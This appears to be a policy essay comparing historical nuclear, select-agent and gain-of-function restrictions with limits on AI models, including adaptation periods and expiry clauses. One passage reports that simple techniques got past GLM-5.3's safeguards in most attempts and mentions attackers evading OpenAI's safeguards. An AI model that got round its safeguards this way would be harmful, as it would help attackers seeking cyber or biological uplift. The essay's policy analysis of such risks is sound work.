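In May 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. It gave them basic computing and technical help but no classified information. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that Livermore's weapons experts apparently judged credible. The experts also thought the three could have designed a simpler weapon sooner, though a country would have struggled to get the enriched uranium to build it.

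The experiment ended with a design on paper, just as some studies of AI-assisted biological attacks end with experts grading a written plan. It is good evidence that secrecy could not keep a basic design from a country with a few capable physicists, but it does not show that such a country could have built the bomb.

Judging by the Manhattan Project's spending, producing the material for the first atomic bombs was harder than designing them. More than 80% of the project's roughly $1.9 billion went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Such plants and reactors are large and expensive, so governments can look for them, and international inspectors can measure what they produce.

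In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Control of materials probably explains much of the difference, but so do alliances, treaties and the fact that many countries decided they didn't want a bomb.

Secrecy still mattered for the hardest step in making a bomb, which was producing the scarce material. The most damaging leak came in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, copied designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan used them to make material for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

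For AI and biology, this suggests restricting help with whatever step stops most attackers. Finding facts about pathogens is probably not that step, since novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had internet access and still mostly failed. A model that could reliably explain why an experiment failed would be more like Khan's drawings.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on materials, which are harder for governments to control in biology. Uranium is scarce and hard to enrich, but a virus copies itself, and the equipment for growing one is common in ordinary laboratories. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the nearest substitute for guarding uranium, but it is a weaker barrier. Advocates of restricting AI can reasonably reply that this makes knowledge matter more in biology. Secrecy would then be more valuable if it works, but no easier to maintain.

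The advanced chips that developers need to train leading models are a closer parallel to uranium, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track them for this reason. But a country needs more uranium to build a second bomb, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist and antinuclear activist, used public sources and interviews to write an article that claimed to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued when the Department of Energy learned that *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was going to print it. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication.

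Warren compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly blocking the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom to publish for a while, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. The argument for testing AI models before anyone publishes their weights has the same form.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out similar ideas. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. By suing, officials had also signaled that the article was worth reading. There is no sign that the article enabled any country to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so a country would still have had to get uranium or plutonium.

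Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether it could stop people from publishing dangerous technical information that they had worked out for themselves. The Bernstein case on encryption also ended without settling the question. A law against publishing AI weights would reopen it, and Warren's reasoning would help the government most if the government could show that a particular model gave real help to someone making a pandemic virus. That would be hard to show with the evidence now public.

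### Lists of dangerous organisms

American law on pathogens restricts the organisms themselves. In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail, and Congress responded with a law in 1996. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the law required health officials to list dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories.

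After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted access to dangerous pathogens. A 2002 law required laboratories working with them to register and submit their staff to FBI background checks. Government agencies then added stricter rules for their own laboratories, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

*Pathogen Security* recounts a warning by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological attack. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested that idea by counting papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. For comparison, they used a common hospital bacterium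 that was not on the select agent list.

More scientists were publishing more papers, and more institutions were working together. But authors were leaving the field faster than in the comparison group, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding.

The rules probably caused only part of that increase. Federal funding for biological defense rose sharply after the letters, and new grants take years to produce papers. Some of the money also went into training and buildings. Even so, Dias and colleagues measured what a restriction cost the people it was meant to protect. No such measurement exists for the encryption dispute or the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Their results suggest that defenders can keep working under restrictions if somebody pays the extra cost. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic covered some of that cost by providing free use of the model.

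The benefit is harder to measure. Anthrax attacks were so rare before 2001 that their absence since then is weak evidence that the rules work. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the letters, kept his access to anthrax until late 2007 despite several years of the new vetting. Many listed organisms also occur in nature, where an attacker could look for them without going through a registered laboratory.

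Lists also leave gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, notes that the select-agent rules cover whole genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences. DNA-order screening is supposed to catch the shorter sequences.

Tiered access to AI models relies on the same kind of vetting. A company can cut off a user of a hosted model at once, which is an advantage over the select-agent rules, since a stolen vial is hard to recover. But only a few hundred laboratories handle select agents, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Vetting every user would be impractical, so tiered access works only if very few people need the restricted abilities. That seems true of detailed help with dangerous viruses, but it is much less true of help with finding software flaws.

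### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each reported making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Research that gives a pathogen new abilities is called gain-of-function research. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and what warning signs to look for.

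The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, feared that someone could misuse the results. In December 2011 it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Researchers with a legitimate need could get those details separately.

This was an early proposal for tiered access, and it failed because nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details secret once many laboratories had them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 thought nobody could set one up quickly and favored full publication. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference.

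In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his manuscript to *Science*, and he applied under protest. The dispute delayed both papers by some months, but they were published in full, including their methods. Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

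AI companies that run tiered access programs have solved part of the board's problem, but only while the model stays on their own computers. If a company gave the weights to a hundred vetted laboratories, one careless laboratory could make them public, which is the same difficulty the board faced in 2012.

### Pauses in research

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released new policies for work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents a month after the researchers resumed.

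In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed accidents in its laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, let ten of them continue.

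The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review, in which a panel at the health department weighed a project's risks and benefits before NIH could fund it. The panel approved flu projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The government did not announce these approvals, and the public learned of them from a 2019 report in *Science*.

The separate rules for research that someone could turn into a weapon affected few projects. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that officials checked a few hundred projects on 15 listed pathogens and found that only a handful needed special attention.

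Nobody seems to have measured whether either pause made anyone safer. This would be hard to measure because laboratory accidents that start an epidemic are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even without a pause. The pauses delayed eleven projects by up to three years and led the government to create new review procedures. The papers that started the dispute stayed public throughout.

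The reasons for restriction had also changed. In 2011 the biosecurity board worried that people might misuse published results, but by 2014 officials worried mostly about accidents. A funding rule is much better suited to preventing accidents than misuse, since attackers rarely seek government funding. The funding pauses are therefore weaker evidence about deterring attackers than the publication dispute is.

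### The order of May 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument, because some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan where the United States had funded work on bat viruses. In May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more experiments (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, gave the new rules an A minus. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

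On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready. The following month, NIH announced that it would end support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

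The replacement took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of result that could seriously harm society. They include making a pathogen more harmful or contagious, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, and reviving an extinct one. A new independent body must first review any project that might produce such a result. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and they or their institution can lose federal research money for up to five years for a violation.

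Earlier policies on high-risk life science research relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the new policy applies to experiments with any pathogen, depending on their possible consequences. It can therefore cover work with organisms that nobody thought to list, but it makes researchers less sure which experiments fall under the rules.

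Lipsitch now thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). A microbiologists' society warns that stopping broad categories of research will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, is glad that it would bar experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson (2026), *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

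The suspended projects give the critics some support. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also stopped some antibody research. These are odd targets for a rule meant to prevent a pandemic, though the suspension was always supposed to be provisional.

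NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps the projects paused until the agency issues its own rules. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do this in one passage (until 17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (until mid-January 2027). NIH does not appear to have published its rules by late November, when the suspension had lasted more than eighteen months.

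The ban mostly doesn't cover privately funded work, and Jones Day (2026) notes that extending it to all American institutions would require new legislation. But institutions that receive federal money must report potentially dangerous work that others pay for.

Designing a new pathogen on a computer does not violate the policy unless the project involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The rules apply once a federally funded laboratory plans to make the organism. A White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy places almost no restrictions on AI models themselves. In a *Nature* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on such research take account of risks from AI.

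Applying the policy only to physical work makes sense for preventing accidents, since a design on a computer cannot escape. But it does little about an attacker who uses the design in a private laboratory. Safeguards on the AI model would affect that attacker earlier than any rule in the policy.

### Who complied, and who checked

| | Nuclear weapons | Select agents | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
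| What the government restricted | Information, and later the trade in nuclear materials | Possession and transfer of listed organisms | Briefly the details of two papers, then federal money |
| Who complied | American laboratories and companies; rival states built bombs anyway | Registered American laboratories | Flu researchers, then laboratories that depend on federal grants |
| How long it lasted | Since 1946 | Since 1996, with stricter rules from 2001 | One year, then three years, then from May 2025 |
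| Who reviewed it | The agency that kept the secrets | Health and agriculture officials, who update the list | An advisory board, then officials in the department that paid for the research |

The people who complied with earlier restrictions had a laboratory, a grant or a career to lose. Leading AI developers also have much to lose, so a rule for developers could work much as the select-agent rules do, at least within one country. A rule that depends on users behaving well would not stop the people it is meant to stop.

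AI differs from all three cases because a model can guide work as well as provide information. Fouchier's paper was useful only to someone who already understood virology, but a model can explain the same paper to a beginner and suggest what to try next. The laboratory trial suggests that models often gave wrong advice in 2025. Once their advice is reliable, publishing their weights could probably have larger effects than the earlier cases suggest.

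The reviewers were not independent. The Department of Energy decided which of its own secrets to keep, and the health department judged research that its own agencies wanted to fund. Outsiders could not check the most important decisions about pathogen research, even though the American oversight system may be the world's most rigorous, as Wolinetz (2024) suggested in testimony to the Senate. AI companies are in a similar position when they decide whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold.

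As a partial remedy, the 2026 pathogen policy lets the independent body audit each year up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the rules. Regulators could similarly retest a random sample of the models that AI developers declare safe to publish. They would have to retest open-weight models before release.

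## Time-limited restrictions: adaptation periods and expiry clauses

Some people who accept that attackers will gain from AI argue that this advantage is often temporary, so a limit should end once defenses are ready. American nuclear secrets, by contrast, have no expiry date, and the flu researchers' planned 60-day pause lasted a year. Whether such a limit works depends on how long it can hold and how long the defenses take.

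### Why a capability gets cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to better chips, which do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. Suppose chips halve the price of computation every two years and algorithms halve the amount needed every eight months, which is roughly in line with estimates from the early 2020s. The cost then falls fourfold a year. A capability that initially costs $100 million would cost $25 million a year later and about $1.6 million after three years, when many more organizations could afford it.

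Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. The same savings let the richest developers train better models on their existing budgets, which is the performance effect. The leaders can therefore stay ahead while the capabilities they have already built spread to others.

Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, drew a policy conclusion from this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts most of their argument, agreeing that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that enough people would try one, and that society isn't ready. She rejects only the conclusion that governments should indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

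Toner's reason is that a policy can target either the best models of the day or a fixed level of ability. Export controls on chips suit the first target, because training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of chips. The ability to help a novice attack the power grid is an example of the second, and a gaming computer may reach it a couple of years after a giant data center does. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

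Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Governments can lengthen this time by forecasting the capability sooner or by delaying its wide release, which she supports for limited periods. Many of the preparations she lists, such as stockpiling masks and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, don't require AI. She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and thinks they would be more credible if they said so.

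*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, whereas a restriction limits the spread itself. The paper distinguishes measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the results. For ransomware in a hospital, that could mean arresting the gang, patching the server and restoring the records from backups. If victims can recover quickly, a government can lift a restriction before defenses stop every attack. This applies less to epidemics, because deaths cannot be reversed.

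### How long open models take to catch up

Once somebody publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, no safeguard reliably keeps attackers from using it. Researchers therefore estimate the length of the adaptation period from how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the gap for hacking alone.

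Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the US government's estimate of one Chinese model's lag. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compares the release dates of individual models using a commercial index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, from 16 October.

| Measured by | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
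|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open model on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, according to Digital Watch | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

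The figures don't show a clear trend. The gap in general ability grew slightly from the three months Epoch measured for 2023 to 2025, while the gap in hacking shrank from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch thinks its general figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies keep some of their best closed models unreleased. The gap also depends on the model. Kimi K3 came close to the leaders in general ability, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking.

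Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. One distant hint is that open models trail by about seven months on Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. A model guiding a novice through laboratory work would also need to interpret photographs.

### What one company can buy

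The release of GLM-5.3 shows how long an open-weight model took to match the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days later. The leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were about right when they warned on 22 June that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

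Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on Anthropic's test of building exploits for Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Epoch's less dramatic figure of 6 to 7 months covers a wider range of hacking skills, on which GLM-5.3 apparently did less well.

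Anthropic's restriction probably gave defenders a head start of less than 143 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated network within about a month. For the skills in that simulation, the head start lasted about a month if attackers could get past OpenAI's safeguards, and just under five months otherwise. Anthropic could not have extended it by waiting longer, because it had no control over Z.ai.

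A rule that bound every large developer, including the Chinese ones, would stay effective longer. Under the assumptions above, a group with a tenth of the original developer's budget could train an equivalent model after about 20 months, and a group with a hundredth after about 40. Distillation and published research would shorten both periods. Even this optimistic case gives defenders only a few years, and it would require an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't exist.

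The capability is also cheaper to use by the time it spreads. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. A developer who blogs as jyn calculates that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, can run at home on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware.

### Five months of preparation

The table uses five months as a typical lag and compares it with the time various defenses need. Two of the rates come from counts in 2026. The plant's 20-year cycle and the ten years for clean air are assumptions.

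| Defense | Time needed | What defenders could finish in five months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in well-staffed software such as Firefox | Weeks to a few months | Most of the known flaws |
| Fixing the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November | More than three years at the 2026 pace | About 10% |
| Replacing the controllers in a power or water plant | 20 years | About 2% |
| Installing clean-air equipment in most shared buildings | 10 years | About 4% |
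| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | 100 to 326 days after scientists identify it | Nothing, unless they prepare a prototype |

A short restriction is enough for software like Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed as many security bugs in April 2026 as in the previous 14 months. After that, attackers can try to turn each new fix into an exploit before users receive it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. A longer restriction would not have solved this problem, because there will always be another patch. Mozilla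 has to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

A power plant can fix few of its controllers in five months. jyn thinks that deploying fixes is now harder than finding or writing them, because critical systems often need a technician on site or a gradual rollout that avoids downtime. But a plant could use the time to disconnect its most exposed machines, which takes much less work than replacing them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

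The vaccine row differs from the others because scientists cannot start on a vaccine for a virus they have never seen. Delaying a model's public release by five more months would therefore not make that vaccine available any sooner. A delay helps only with work that can start before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines, building spare factory capacity and making masks.

Cleaning indoor air also benefits from extra time, but very slowly. Suppose filters and lamps in every shared building would block 25% of transmission. Five months of work would equip 4% of the buildings and block about 1% of transmission, so a virus that would otherwise infect 105 million people in 100 days would still infect about 86 million. After five years of work, it would infect about 7 million.

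### Four ways to end a restriction

The simplest expiry clause sets a date in advance, which requires guessing how fast other people will work. Z.ai did this in August when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. According to Axios, only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Everybody could plan around the date, but it came too early. CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking skills on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Two weeks may be long enough to test a model, but even a well-staffed team like Mozilla's took about a month to fix the flaws a comparable model had found.

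A government could instead end a restriction when inspectors confirm that defenses are in place, for example when nine in ten water utilities have patched or isolated their control systems. This would tie the restriction directly to its purpose, but it requires a trustworthy count, and Anthropic's own totals of patched flaws were inconsistent. The larger problem is that the condition may never be met, because the restriction gives the utilities it protects less reason to hurry. Their old controllers could delay everyone else's access for 20 years.

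The third option is to lift a restriction once an equivalent model is public. OpenAI's safety framework has contained a version of this since April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause keeps restrictions from burdening honest users after they stop hindering attackers. jyn makes the related point that a blanket ban on Mythos or Astra would take away defenders' most powerful tools just as attackers got good ones.

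But under this clause the least careful developer in the world decides when every restriction ends, whether or not the defenses are ready. People would also argue about what counts as equivalent. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on the Chrome test but was still months behind the leading closed models on Epoch's broader measure.

The last option is a short restriction that the government must justify again each time it expires. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the underlying principle that the more extraordinary a government intervention is, the stronger its justification should be. To renew the restriction, the government would have to show that the capability isn't already public, that attackers would gain from it, and that a narrower rule wouldn't be enough. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would have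 failed at the first renewal, since Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger. Lawfare doubts that an arbitrary process with unknown standards and obscure rules can produce reliable safety benefits.

Renewal often becomes routine, though. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and by 2025 presidents had renewed it more than forty times. Congress let the Export Administration Act lapse in August 2001, but President Bush kept its export controls in force under emergency powers, and presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Officials have an incentive to keep renewing restrictions because they would be blamed if one lapsed before an attack, but they rarely suffer for renewing one that isn't needed.

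The burden of proof for renewing a restriction is especially hard to set in biology, because biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is no evidence that the restriction works. If the government has to prove that the restriction prevented an attack, every restriction will end at its first renewal, but if it only has to say that an attack is possible, it can renew restrictions indefinitely. A workable standard would require evidence about the model, such as results from laboratory trials with novices, and about progress on defenses.

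For hacking, the evidence seems to best support restrictions that expire after a few months, or sooner if an equivalent open model appears. Defenders can do most of the work on maintained software in that time, and plants that need 20 years to adapt gain little from another six months. The expiry clause should also name a specific ability, because a limit on whichever model is strongest never expires, as a stronger one always replaces it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limit with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models with the strongest hacking skills.

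### When the period is too short

In biology, the adaptation period may never be long enough. If clean air takes ten years and an open model matches the restricted one within a year, no expiry clause can give defenders enough time. Toner admits that attacks may still do enormous damage because the period is too short or the defenses are too hard to build. She still thinks using the time well is a better plan than trying to stop the spread.

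Toner also thought in 2025 that the adaptation period had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it beat most virologists on questions in their own fields. The open model Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, scores slightly higher than o3 in Epoch's data on general ability. If general ability is a fair guide to virology, the adaptation period lasted about nine months. The United States wrote new rules for DNA orders in 2026, but American and British funding for biological defense has gone mostly to medicines and vaccines.

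The laboratory trial suggests that the adaptation period is longer than nine months. Novices using mid-2025 models were little or no better at laboratory work than novices without them, so the public release of an equivalent model may not have helped attackers much. The adaptation period ends when an open model can reliably help a novice complete the physical work, and nobody knows when that will be. Waiting for proof before buying masks would waste the time available to prepare.

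Advocates of restriction could respond to a short period by asking for a longer one, but a narrower restriction is easier to defend. Withholding a whole model for ten years would deprive every user of it. Blocking detailed help with growing contagious viruses would inconvenience some thousands of virologists, who could apply for vetted access. That burden is small enough that the restriction could last until inspectors had confirmed that masks and air-cleaning systems were in place, even if that took a decade.

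More developers might accept a narrow limit than a broad one, though it would be no more effective against an open model from a developer who ignores it. Z.ai and Moonshot would lose a great deal of business if they stopped publishing weights, but very little if they left one branch of virology out of their training data, and Beijing has as much to fear from an epidemic as Washington does. So far neither government has asked them to leave it out, and the outright prohibitions in China's draft export rules don't cover biology.
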